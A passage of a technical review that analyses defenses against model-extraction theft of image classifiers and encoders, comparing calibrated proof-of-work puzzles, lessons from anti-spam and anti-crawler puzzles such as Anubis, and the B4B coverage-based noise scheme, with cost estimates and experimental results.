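Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, built a separate version of the puzzle defense and found a much smaller gap between attackers and honest users than Dziedzic and colleagues did. For 5,000 queries to a CIFAR10 classifier, an honest user needed 48,047 seconds, the Knockoff attack 299,563 and the similar CopyCat attack 374,146. The attackers took 6 to 8 times as long as the honest user, who waited more than 13 hours. The computer and probably the settings differed from those of Dziedzic and colleagues, so the two sets of times aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap depends on the implementation. Fukuda also measured CopyCat's electricity use at 11.52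 kilowatt-hours, about 360 yen at the price in the paper, or roughly $2.50 at the time.

### A thief with the right pictures

The MixMatch attack gets labels for some pictures and collects an equal number of similar pictures without labels. During training, the copy's own predictions fill in the missing labels, so the attack needs few queries. On MNIST, 100 queries were enough to train a copy with 98.0% accuracy.

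The puzzles did almost nothing to hinder MixMatch. On CIFAR10, its running time rose from 131.8 to 163 seconds, about the same proportional increase as for the honest user, and its copy reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the original. Knockoff took hours and produced a worse copy. The average privacy cost per query was 2.80 points for MixMatch and 2.79 for the honest user, so the server had no basis for giving MixMatch harder puzzles.

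Dziedzic and colleagues also trained copies on the answers given to the honest user, which is why the rows for that user include an accuracy. On MNIST and SVHN, these copies came within a percentage point of the originals' accuracy. Anyone with suitable images could therefore steal those classifiers without MixMatch, while doing no more proof of work than an honest user.

So the meter mostly detects pictures unfamiliar to the classifier, and is a poor guide to how much a thief gains from the answers. On CIFAR10, after 9,000 queries, copies trained on Knockoff's answers and on the honest user's answers had nearly the same accuracy, 64.0% and 65.7%, but Knockoff's answers took 131 times as long to get. Dziedzic and colleagues mention a similar result as a reason not to base the puzzle's difficulty on the number of queries alone, since an attack with unsuitable pictures can do as well as an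 honest user after the same number. But if the two accounts learned about the same amount, a defense that measured learning should have made them wait about equally long.

PATE's original purpose helps explain the mismatch. It was designed to train a new model, the student, on the teachers' answers while revealing little about the private training data. Papernot and colleagues point out that the privacy cost is lowest when the teachers agree, and that these answers are also more likely to be correct, which makes them more useful to the student. A thief also trains a model on the answers it receives, and PATE is designed to keep the privacy cost of such training low. MixMatch even trains in a similar way, with a limited number of labels and a supply of unlabeled pictures.

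Dziedzic and colleagues reply that a thief may be unable to collect pictures like the victim's. This reply is reasonable for medical scans, for example, but weak for photographs of animals and vehicles.

Honest customers with unusual pictures could face long waits. The simulated honest users all drew their queries at random from one collection, so their totals followed the expected line closely. Real customers would vary more. If a CIFAR10 customer's pictures scored just 5% above average, the total after 9,000 queries would be about 1,257 points too high, and the formula would set a wait of more than three hours for the next batch. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest accepting a range of totals when honest customers differ substantially. But a wider range would also make it easier for thieves to avoid long waits, since Knockoff's total on CIFAR10 was only 18% above the honest one.

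Weak teachers may explain this narrow margin. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), the original PATE paper, notes that each of $n$ teachers trains on only $1/n$ of the data. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers for CIFAR10, which leaves 1,000 images each. Teachers trained on so few probably disagree about many ordinary images. On MNIST, an easier task, Knockoff's total was about twice the honest one.

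### Attackers who know the rules

Dziedzic and colleagues also designed attackers who know about the defense. One, EntropyRev, uses its own partly trained copy to guess which queries will need little puzzle work. With pictures like the victim's, it reduced the work somewhat, but its copies were usually less accurate. Another, WorstCase, knows each query's exact privacy cost and chooses the queries with the lowest. It gained little with pictures like the victim's, because their privacy costs differed little. An attacker with such pictures already does only as much work as an honest user, so it doesn't need these strategies.

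The paper also tests whether knowing how much work each query requires helps an attacker whose pictures are unlike the classifier's training data. This test uses a variant of the meter that needs only one classifier and takes its votes from the labels of the training pictures most similar to the query. The times for this variant aren't comparable with those in the table. On SVHN, WorstCase got 25,000 answers to ImageNet photographs in 254 seconds, slightly less than the honest user's 257 seconds, and made a copy with 88.3% accuracy. Knockoff needed 247,506 seconds for the same number of answers and reached 92.5%. WorstCase saved much less time on the other two classifiers, where it took at least about half as long as Knockoff.

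The SVHN result is a serious failure if attackers can learn the costs in advance. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that they can't, because even when a server returns class scores, an attacker can estimate a query's cost only after receiving the answer. The results for EntropyRev, which has to guess the costs, support this argument. With the wrong pictures, its cost was 9% lower than Knockoff's on SVHN, the same on CIFAR10 and higher on MNIST. Still, the difficulty of each puzzle reveals roughly how far an account's total has drifted, so the costs are not entirely secret.

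Another attacker mixed pictures like the victim's with other pictures. It had less puzzle work to do than CopyCat and made a better copy, but it did worse than an attacker who used only pictures like the victim's. All of these attackers worked from a single account.

### Splitting the bill among accounts

Because puzzle difficulty grows exponentially with the drift from the expected total, a thief benefits from splitting queries across accounts. On MNIST, Knockoff's total drifted by about 0.27 points per query, reaching 2,725 points after 10,000 queries from one account. If the thief split those queries evenly across ten accounts, each would end up about 273 points off, and its last puzzle would be 7.7 times as hard as the easiest one, according to the formula. With a hundred accounts, the last puzzle would be only 1.2 times as hard, so the thief would do little more work than an honest user,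 without changing any of the queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues give two replies to this. The first is that the attacker still has to solve puzzles for every account, which is true, but those puzzles would be easy. Back had already observed, when discussing attempts to overload a server, that one client can easily pose as many clients and give separate puzzles to separate machines.

Their second reply is to drop the account history and price each query by its own privacy cost. This would make the defense stateless. If query $q$ costs $c(q)$, the thief's bill is

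$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(q_i)$$

however the $N$ queries are divided among accounts, so splitting no longer saves anything. Dziedzic and colleagues left this idea for future work, and none of their reported results test it.

The main results depend on the history that this version would give up. A small difference per query adds up to a large one over thousands of queries, while random variation partly cancels out. On CIFAR10, the average Knockoff query scored only 0.49 points higher than the average honest one. To make the Knockoff query take 100 times as long as the honest one with the same kind of formula, $a$ would have to rise from 1.0075 to about 11,400. An honest query one point above the average would then take about 11,400 times as long as an average one.

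How often this would happen depends on how much honest queries vary. Dziedzic and colleagues say that puzzle difficulty varies little among pictures like the training data, which is encouraging. But any honest picture that splits the teachers' votes could get a very hard puzzle, unless difficulty varied much less between queries. That change would also make the puzzles easier for attackers using Knockoff. Attackers using MixMatch would face the same difficulty as honest users under either version, whether they used one account or a hundred.

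### Paying in time, storage or money

Puzzles waste electricity, and people with fast processors solve them sooner. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest proof of elapsed time as an alternative. The server sets a waiting time, the user's processor stays reserved but idle for that long, and secure instructions built into the processor certify that the time has passed, so a faster processor gives no advantage. Users without the necessary hardware could rent it from a cloud provider, but a thief could also rent many processors and wait on them all at once.

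The waiting time would also reveal how much work the server requires for an answer. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), who present a defense for encoders in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, note that an attacker might use it to work out how the server calculates that amount. They suggest splitting the wait into random shorter ones.

Fukuda proposed proof of spacetime, which makes users store data for a certain period. In his tests, this reduced the honest user's time from 48,047 to 30,685 seconds, while the Knockoff attacker's rose from 299,563 to 360,930. Electricity use fell for both. Storage cost almost nothing compared with electricity, so the burden on the attacker was still mainly time.

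The provider could also charge more money for queries that reveal more, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) mention in a blog post about the puzzle system. The provider would receive the money, whereas the work spent on a puzzle benefits no one. But each of these alternatives needs the same estimate of what a query reveals, and would undercharge an attacker who uses MixMatch if that estimate came from PATE.

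### Why the method does not carry over to encoders

In their paper on stolen encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues considered calibrated puzzles but found no good way to calibrate them. PATE counts votes for classes, but an encoder returns a vector. A provider could train many encoders on separate parts of its data, but their vectors would be hard to compare, because two encoders can organize pictures in much the same way and still give completely different numbers for the same picture. The variant with a single classifier doesn't help either, because it takes its votes from the labels of training pictures, and encoders commonly learn from data without labels.

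For classifiers, the server could instead measure the entropy of the model's class probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. In the timing test, this added almost no time to answering a query. But entropy requires probabilities that add up to one, and the numbers in an embedding aren't probabilities. The provider could compute the entropy of the input picture itself, for example from the variety of its pixel values, but Dziedzic and colleagues point out that this wouldn't measure what the encoder's answer reveals.

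Even with a suitable measure, the server would need to know what total to expect from an honest customer. A provider can't predict this for an encoder because customers' legitimate queries vary too much. Detectors like PRADA face the same problem.

The remaining option is a small puzzle of fixed difficulty, which Dziedzic and colleagues say could keep users from flooding the service with requests. It would add little to the cost of theft. If each puzzle took one second and a core-hour cost five cents, 100,000 answers would cost a thief an extra $1.39. To raise that to $1,000, each puzzle would have to take 12 minutes, and a shop would then need 600 hours of processor time to embed its 3,000 product photographs.

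No one appears to have built and tested calibrated puzzles for embeddings since then. *BESA* (2025) sorts the existing defenses for encoders into detection, watermarking and perturbation, with no category for puzzles. In the closest proposal, Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a provider could set the difficulty of a puzzle, or the length of a wait, by how much of the embedding space an account has covered. Measuring coverage doesn't require votes or class probabilities. However, they mention puzzles only as an option, and their own system instead returns noisier embeddings to accounts with high coverage.

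## What computational puzzles did against spam and web crawlers

Computational puzzles have a longer record outside machine learning. Researchers proposed them against junk email in 1992, and since 2025 many websites have used them against crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. Critics' calculations in both cases apply to model extraction with few changes.

### Paying for email with computing time

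In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to compute something moderately hard. They didn't want to charge money, because they thought a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp.

They called the computation a pricing function and wanted it to take, for example, 10 seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. They also required that solving many puzzles take about as much computation per puzzle as solving one, so that a bulk mailer couldn't prepare once and then solve each puzzle quickly. In their simplest function, the sender computes a square root modulo a prime number $p$. Given $x$, the sender has to find a $y$ such that $y^2$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. Checking $y$ takes one multiplication, while finding it takes about a thousand if $p$ is 1,024 bits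 long. The sender derives $x$ from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody can use one solution for many emails.

A puzzle that stops junk mail would also stop a conference from mailing its call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore included two exemptions. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles and could sell its use to legitimate bulk mailers. Each recipient could also keep a list of correspondents exempt from the puzzles.

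### How hard would the puzzle have to be?

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, looked for a puzzle that would stop spammers but not honest senders. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and they assumed that the spammer wants another $1 in profit. Spammers at the time could charge about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that puzzles might bring that price back. At 0.1 cents, the machine has to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2. To keep it below that number, each puzzle must take at least

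$$\frac{86{,}400 \text{ seconds per day}}{2{,}000 \text{ messages per day}} = 43.2 \text{ seconds}$$

An average honest machine would spend 43 minutes a day on such puzzles. The limit of 2,000 messages is 33 times what that machine sends, but spammers would buy fast computers, while honest senders would use whatever they had. Even puzzles designed to run at similar speeds on all computers ran four times faster on some than on others, which reduced the margin from 33 to 8.

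Spammers could also use other people's computers. The MyDoom virus had infected an estimated half a million to several million machines in January 2004. A hijacked machine that sends spam attracts complaints, but one that only solves puzzles could go unnoticed for a long time. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and wanted to limit spam to 1% of legitimate email. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, so that a machine could send only 250 messages a day. The average honest machine would need 5.8 hours a day to send its 60 emails, and could send only about four times that many.

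Many honest people send far more email than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 93.5% of machines sent fewer than 60 emails, but the looser limit would still have stopped 0.62% of customers from sending all their mail, and the stricter one 1.56%. The hourly figures were worse, at 5% and 13%, because many people switch on a computer shortly before they write, while a spammer's machines run all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle for every email couldn't work, and that a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest senders and spammers.

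### Cheaper puzzles for senders with a good record

Adam Back suggested requiring a puzzle only for the first contact between two people. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, worked out another variant that sets the difficulty by the sender's reputation. A new sender solves a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails. If a filter flags none of them as spam, later puzzles take 10 seconds, but one flagged message brings back the 350-second puzzles for the next 14 emails.

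In Liu and Camp's simulation, the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52. Most of those 52 seconds came from the filter's mistakes, since each false alarm raises the computation required for 14 emails. Liu and Camp wrote that spammers should have to do at least ten times as much work as honest senders, but in the simulation the ratio was only about seven.

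This scheme depends mostly on its spam filter. An email provider has a fairly good one, partly because people recognize spam when they read it. An embedding provider has no equivalent, because the photographs a thief submits don't go to a recipient who could complain. A spammer can also gain a good reputation by hijacking a machine with no history of sending spam. Liu acknowledged in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that email services had not widely adopted proof of work and that related schemes had not been shown to reduce spam worldwide.

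### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Xe Iaso, a programmer, wrote Anubis after AI crawlers overloaded her server. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reports that people downloaded it nearly 200,000 times within months of its release in January 2025, and that its users included UNESCO and the open-source projects GNOME and FFmpeg.

Anubis sits between a website and its visitors. It sends the visitor's browser a small puzzle, which the browser solves by running JavaScript (Help Net Security, *Anubis*, 2025). The browser then receives a token that lets it load further pages without another puzzle. The puzzle is the same kind as in Hashcash, with the difficulty counted in hexadecimal zeros. The default of four zeros takes 65,536 attempts on average.

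Much of the early benefit against AI scrapers probably came from requiring JavaScript rather than from the amount of computation. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso explains that the most common AI scrapers couldn't run JavaScript, so any task written in it would have stopped them. Iaso also says that Anubis lets a scraper through if it solves the puzzle, because at that point it works like a browser. Embedding services wouldn't get this benefit, because their customers connect through programs instead of browsers. The provider would have to publish a way for those programs to solve the puzzles, and thieves could use it too.

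In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy calculated that solving the puzzles would cost a crawler approximately zero. He used the project's GitHub star count, 11,508, as a stand-in for the number of websites running Anubis. A free virtual machine from Google could try about two million hashes a second. At the default difficulty, it would need about six minutes to earn a token from all of those sites, and each token was good for a week. Ormandy also found that Anubis accepted the same solution twice, a mistake the maintainer fixed within minutes of his report.

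This estimate assumes that crawlers keep their tokens, but many don't and have to solve a new puzzle for every page. Even so, at the speed Ormandy measured, a puzzle takes 1/32 of a second, so a million pages would take 8.7 hours of processor time, which would cost 43 cents at five cents an hour.

Some crawlers started to solve the puzzles. In *Codeberg*, a forum user named Pro relayed a report from the code-hosting site Codeberg that AI crawlers had learned to solve them and were slowing the site badly. Konstantin Ryabitsev of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, posted as Ryabitsev-Prime that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros, and that with six, only extremely patient people could still use the site.

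Requiring more zeros doesn't help much, because a crawler can use a program that computes hashes much faster than a browser does. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) assumes that JavaScript in a browser tries half a million hashes a second and that a program written for speed tries 50 million. At those rates, a puzzle with six zeros takes a person's browser 34 seconds on average and a crawler's program a third of a second.

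Crawlers still heavily loaded kernel.org in August 2026, a year after Ormandy encountered Anubis there. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reported that 14 processor cores were constantly busy turning code changes into web pages for scrapers, more than for all legitimate uses combined. The scrapers could have downloaded the entire history with one command. The report doesn't compare the load with and without Anubis, and it might have been much heavier without it, but the puzzles clearly hadn't made crawling too expensive.

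Anubis's maintainers have treated the puzzle as a stopgap while they look for better ways to recognize automated browsers. The release notes, *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, describe a points system that resembles Liu and Camp's use of reputations. Visitors gain or lose points for features of their requests, and those with more points can get harder challenges. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. Memory speeds vary less between computers than processor speeds do, so this puzzle should narrow the gap in solving time between a phone and a server. It doesn't help against a crawler whose operator can afford to rent servers with enough memory.

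### What the puzzles would cost a model thief

The same conversion works for the calibrated puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues tested on classifiers. With puzzles, the Knockoff attack on their MNIST classifier took 21,283 seconds, and the DataFree attack on CIFAR10 took 2.95 million seconds. The table shows what all of that time would cost if the thief rented one processor core throughout, at Laurie and Clayton's $1 per machine per day, at the five cents per core-hour assumed so far, and at ten times that hourly rate.

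| Attack | Core-hours | At $1 a day | At $0.05 an hour | At $0.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff on MNIST | 5.9 | $0.25 | $0.30 | $2.96 |
| DataFree on CIFAR10 | 819 | $34.14 | $40.97 | $409.72 |

These sums are slightly too high because they include the time spent answering the queries. For DataFree, the puzzles alone took about 2.63 million seconds, which costs $36.50 at five cents an hour.

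The wait isn't much of an obstacle either. Each attempt at a puzzle is independent, so a thief can split the attempts across a thousand cores. They would finish DataFree's 30 days of puzzles in about 44 minutes, for the same $36.50, because the total number of attempts stays the same. The service would still take almost four days to answer 20 million queries. A thief using hijacked machines wouldn't pay for the computation at all.

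The estimated $1 million cost of training a large version of BERT is about 24,000 times what the DataFree attack would cost at five cents a core-hour. The comparison is loose, because the attacks copied small classifiers and nobody has measured how much puzzles would add to the cost of stealing a large encoder. If a thief needs 100,000 answers, a provider that wanted the theft to cost $1 million would have to set puzzles that take 200 core-hours, or $10, per answer. A shop that embeds 3,000 product photographs would then spend $30,000 on computing.

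The thief in this example sends 33 times as many queries as the shop. Laurie and Clayton found the same gap for spammers who buy their machines, before allowing for faster computers. The gap grows if the thief needs more answers, but there is no such gap between the thief and an honest customer with a few million documents.

Calibrated puzzles do better than this when the calibration separates attackers from honest users. On MNIST, the puzzles took the Knockoff attacker almost six hours and the honest user 10 seconds. If a provider made every puzzle 3,400 times as hard, the attacker would pay $1,000 and the honest user would spend 50 cents on 10 hours of computing. That might be reasonable, but an attacker using MixMatch, with pictures like the victim's, would pay only about 40 cents. For encoders, a provider would first need a way to calibrate the puzzles.

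### Who does the waiting

Zakaria compares Anubis to a regressive tax. A crawler can reuse its token for thousands of pages, while people have to wait at each new site, and those with old phones wait longest. If browsers worldwide solve 10 million of these puzzles a day (a guess) and each takes two seconds, people spend a total of about 230 years waiting every year. An administrator of the Haiku operating system's website wrote in *Fighting bad bots* that he had reduced the difficulty to four zeros after people with weaker computers complained.

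An embedding provider would face similar complaints from anyone who uses embeddings on a phone. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle taking 10 seconds on a fast desktop computer of their day could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer. An app developer could have a server solve the puzzles instead, but would have to pay for the server.

Small firms that embed their customers' searches would pay for puzzles for as long as they stayed in business. If a shop gets one search a second and each embedding requires a one-second puzzle, the puzzles would keep one core busy all year, at a cost of $438. OpenAI would charge about $41 for the embeddings themselves, at 10 tokens per search. A thief would solve 100,000 such puzzles only once, for $1.39.

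A provider could exempt customers it knows, as Dwork and Naor suggested for email, and require puzzles only from newcomers. The shop would soon no longer have to solve them. But Liu and Camp's initial requirement of 14 puzzles, at 350 seconds each, costs about seven cents in computing per account, so a thief could meet it for a hundred accounts for $6.81.

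## Tracking how much of the embedding space an account has seen

An encoder's embedding space has no classes or leaves, so a provider has to divide it up to track coverage. B4B, the system by Dubiński and colleagues, divides it into 4,096 buckets. It counts how many buckets an account's embeddings have landed in and adds more noise to the account's answers as the count rises. A third part of B4B gives each account its own version of the space, to deal with thieves who use several accounts. In tests with a single account, B4B badly damaged the stolen copies and barely affected honest users, but those users had very narrow needs.

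### One job, one region

A provider usually trains a general-purpose encoder on much more varied data than any one customer will send. A shop that sends photographs of shoes gets back vectors from the part of the space where the encoder puts shoes. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder must learn how it embeds shoes, dogs, street signs and everything else, so the thief's vectors should spread much more widely.

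Dubiński and colleagues support this with a plot. They ran four image collections through an encoder trained on ImageNet and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to draw the vectors in two dimensions. Clothing, house numbers and two collections of animals and vehicles, CIFAR10 and STL10, formed small, separate clusters. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of a 2,048-dimensional space. CIFAR10 and STL10 also have nearly the same classes, so if their clusters are separate, the encoder must be responding partly to something else, perhaps image size (32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR10, 96 by 96 in STL10). An account's region may therefore depend as much on where its images came from as on the task they are used for.

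They also point to earlier thefts in which more varied queries made better copies. Dziedzic and colleagues used the InfoNCE objective to train two copies of an encoder, one with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the other with 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures. The ImageNet copy did better on all five downstream tasks, by margins ranging from 2 points on CIFAR100 to 11 on house numbers. So a thief gains from variety, but the gain was moderate at this number of queries.

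### Sorting embeddings into buckets

B4B assigns vectors to buckets by locality-sensitive hashing. Unlike the hash functions used in puzzles, a locality-sensitive hash function $H$ tends to put nearby vectors in the same bucket. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ at distance $d(a,b)$, it satisfies

$$\Pr[H(a)=H(b)] \ge P_1 \ \text{ if } d(a,b) \le T, \qquad \Pr[H(a)=H(b)] \le P_2 \ \text{ if } d(a,b) \ge fT$$

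where $T$ is a distance threshold, $f$ is a factor greater than 1, and $P_1$ is much larger than $P_2$.

Random projections are one way to build such a function. The provider usually picks a few random directions once and keeps them. For each direction, it multiplies each number in an embedding by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. It writes down 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if not, and the digits from all the directions form the bucket's name. Here is an example with two-dimensional embeddings and two directions, (1, −1) and (1, 2).

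| Picture | Embedding | Sum for (1, −1) | Sum for (1, 2) | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Second cat | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 11 |
| House number | (−0.3, 0.9) | −1.2 | 1.5 | 01 |
| Shoe | (−0.7, −0.2) | −0.5 | −1.1 | 00 |

There are four possible buckets. An account that sends only cats occupies one, for a coverage of 25%, while an account that sends all four pictures occupies three, for a coverage of 75%.

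Each digit records which side of a plane through the origin the vector lies on. If the angle between two vectors is $\theta$ degrees, a random plane leaves them on the same side with probability $1-\theta/180$, so with $k$ planes they share a bucket with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^k$$

Twelve planes give $2^{12}$, or 4,096, buckets. Vectors 10 degrees apart share a bucket about half the time, vectors 30 degrees apart 11% of the time, and vectors at right angles 1 time in 4,096.

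The provider needs only one bit per bucket to record whether an account has reached it. That takes 512 bytes per account, or about half a gigabyte for a million accounts, compared with the 30 terabytes that PRADA's records might need. A bucket also stays occupied once an embedding has landed in it, so a thief who could hide from PRADA behind dummy queries can't lower the number of occupied buckets by sending more pictures.

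Dubiński and colleagues also considered adding up the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between all pairs of an account's embeddings. They rejected this because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries, reaching 1.25 billion for 50,000 queries. However, a provider can get the same total without comparing every pair, by keeping a single running sum of the vectors, each scaled to length 1. A better reason to prefer buckets may be that the average distance falls again when an account sends many similar pictures.

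### Why 4,096 buckets

The number of buckets affects how well coverage separates thieves from other users. With 256 buckets, ImageNet photographs filled all of them after about 50,000 queries. Even a simple job fills a large share of so few buckets, which makes it hard to penalize only thieves. With 16,384 buckets, no collection filled more than 40%. With far more buckets than that, each query would land in its own bucket, and coverage would just count queries.

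With 4,096 buckets, the small collections all stayed below 30% after 50,000 queries. ImageNet photographs reached about 80% after 100,000.

These percentages depend on how an account's embeddings are distributed as well as on how many queries it sends. If embeddings were equally likely to fall into any of the 4,096 buckets, an account would fill 80% of them with about 6,600 queries. The ImageNet photographs took roughly 15 times as many, so their embeddings must be concentrated in some buckets and rarely fall into others. A provider therefore can't calculate in advance what coverage to expect from a customer or a thief, and has to measure it for its own encoder.

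### From coverage to noise

B4B adds Gaussian noise, meaning random amounts drawn from a bell curve, to the numbers in each embedding. If $c$ is the account's coverage, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

The provider chooses $\alpha$, the amount of noise at a coverage of $\beta$. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the curve flat at low coverage. In the main experiments, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, which makes $\sigma$ almost exactly $10^{7.5c-6}$. At 30% coverage, for example, $\sigma$ is about $10^{-3.75}$, or 0.0002.

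| Coverage | Noise ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000005 |
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 40% | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |

The noise doubles with every 4 percentage points of coverage, or about 164 new buckets, so an account at 80% gets more than 5,000 times as much noise as one at 30%. Under the formula, the noise keeps increasing above 80% and reaches 32 at full coverage. Dubiński and colleagues describe 1 as the maximum for this setting, so they may have capped it.

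They chose $\alpha$ after finding that accuracy on their four downstream tasks fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, at a $\sigma$ of about 0.5. They set $\beta$ loosely to leave room for customers with more complex jobs. The small collections stayed below 30% coverage, and the penalty only becomes severe near 80%.

### What a single account could steal

The main test used an encoder that was trained on ImageNet and returns 2,048 numbers per image. Each honest user sent a whole dataset and trained a linear classifier on the returned embeddings. The thieves sent photographs from ImageNet or LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, and trained copies of the encoder with the InfoNCE loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

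| User | Defense | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | 90.41 | 95.08 | 75.47 | 91.22 |
| Honest | B4B | 90.24 | 95.05 | 74.96 | 91.70 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet | None | 65.20 | 64.90 | 62.10 | 88.50 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet | B4B | 35.72 | 31.54 | 19.74 | 70.01 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet | None | 68.10 | 63.10 | 61.50 | 89.00 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet | B4B | 12.01 | 13.94 | 19.96 | 69.63 |
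| Thief, 100,000 LAION | None | 64.92 | 62.51 | 59.02 | 84.54 |
| Thief, 100,000 LAION | B4B | 40.96 | 40.69 | 34.43 | 72.92 |

Honest users lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. The noise probably didn't cause this loss, because a test with B4B's secret transformation and no noise also gave 90.24% on CIFAR10.

On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 12.01% for the copy made from 100,000 ImageNet queries, barely better than guessing. On house numbers it scored about 20%, roughly what a classifier gets by always answering "1", the most common digit in that dataset. It scored 70% on clothing, but that is an easy task. Dubiński and colleagues don't report a score for an untrained encoder, which would show how much of that 70% came from copying the provider.

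With B4B, a thief who sent more ImageNet photographs got a worse copy, because the later answers were noisier and the copy was trained on every answer. An account's first answers have almost no noise, so a thief might get a better copy with fewer than 50,000 queries, the smallest number tested.

The LAION copy performed much better, at 40.96%. Both collections covered a large part of the space, but the noise rises so steeply with coverage that an account with coverage 8 points lower gets only a quarter as much noise. This result is more worrying for a provider, because anyone can collect varied pictures from the web.

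B4B also worked on a second encoder, DINO, which has a different architecture and returns vectors of 1,536 numbers. Accuracy for honest users fell from 94.51% to 94.25% on CIFAR10, and the largest loss on any task was one point, on house numbers. The accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 ImageNet queries fell from 67.92% to 42.02% on CIFAR10, and that of a copy made with 100,000 fell from 75.07% to 19.27%. DINO's vectors are about 1,000 times as long as the first encoder's, so the researchers raised $\alpha$ to 1,000. They also lowered $\beta$ to 60%. A provider would have to repeat this tuning for each new encoder, and the researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to automate. They suggest training a model to choose the noise instead, but it would need many examples.

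### Equal noise for everyone

The simplest alternative is to add the same amount of noise to every answer. Dubiński and colleagues compared two fixed noise levels with B4B, using an honest CIFAR10 user and a thief who sent 50,000 ImageNet queries.

| Noise | Honest user's CIFAR10 accuracy (%) | Copy's CIFAR10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.41 | 65.20 |
| Fixed, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 90.20 | 64.92 |
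| Fixed, $\sigma = 10$ | 65.11 | 36.32 |
| B4B | 90.24 | 35.72 |

The weak noise hindered neither honest users nor attackers, while the strong noise ruined the service for both. The two levels differ by a factor of 100, so a level in between might work better. Dziedzic and colleagues had found in a simple test that fixed noise could lower performance by up to 10% for a copy but only 1% to 2% for honest users. That is still far less protection than B4B gave in this comparison.

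The strong-noise result is hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose $\alpha$. They say accuracy falls to random guessing at a $\sigma$ of about 0.5, yet their honest user kept 65.11% accuracy at 20 times that level, and 76.37% on STL10. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps one classifier was trained on noisy vectors, which made it more tolerant of noise, while the other was trained on clean vectors and tested on noisy ones. The two tests may also have scaled the vectors differently.

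The thief's results raise the same problem. It takes about 100,000 ImageNet queries to reach 80% coverage, so an account that sends 50,000 should never get noise as strong as $\sigma = 1$. According to the formula, $\sigma$ doesn't pass 0.1 until coverage reaches 67%, and a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.1 left the copy almost unharmed. Yet B4B did as much damage as a fixed $\sigma$ of 10. One possible explanation is that the experiment added the noise for the account's final coverage to every answer, not just the last ones. The copies clearly got worse, but another provider shouldn't rely on the published values of $\sigma$.

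Attackers can sometimes remove the noise, too. *BESA* describes a method for recovering perturbed embeddings that raised the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 24.63 percentage points. The method was tested against rounding, keeping only the largest numbers, fixed Gaussian noise and pairs of these, but not against B4B, so it's unclear how well B4B's changing noise would resist it. A provider would at least need to return the same noise when an account repeats an input, because an attacker could average out fresh noise.

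### What stricter settings cost

A provider can make B4B stricter by lowering $\beta$, so that severe noise starts at lower coverage, or by raising $\lambda$, which adds more noise early on. The table gives CIFAR10 accuracy for the settings that Dubiński and colleagues tried on the first encoder, and the noise each setting adds at 30% coverage.

| Setting | $\sigma$ at 30% coverage | Honest user (%) | Copy, 50,000 queries (%) | Copy, 100,000 queries (%) |
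|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 0.0002 | 90.24 | 35.72 | 12.01 |
| $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 0.003 | 90.02 | 28.22 | 17.73 |
| $\beta = 50\%$ | 0.004 | 90.27 | 15.52 | 16.27 |
| $\beta = 30\%$ | 1 | 88.10 | 30.82 | 9.57 |
| $\beta = 30\%$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 90.17 | 19.95 | 10.35 |

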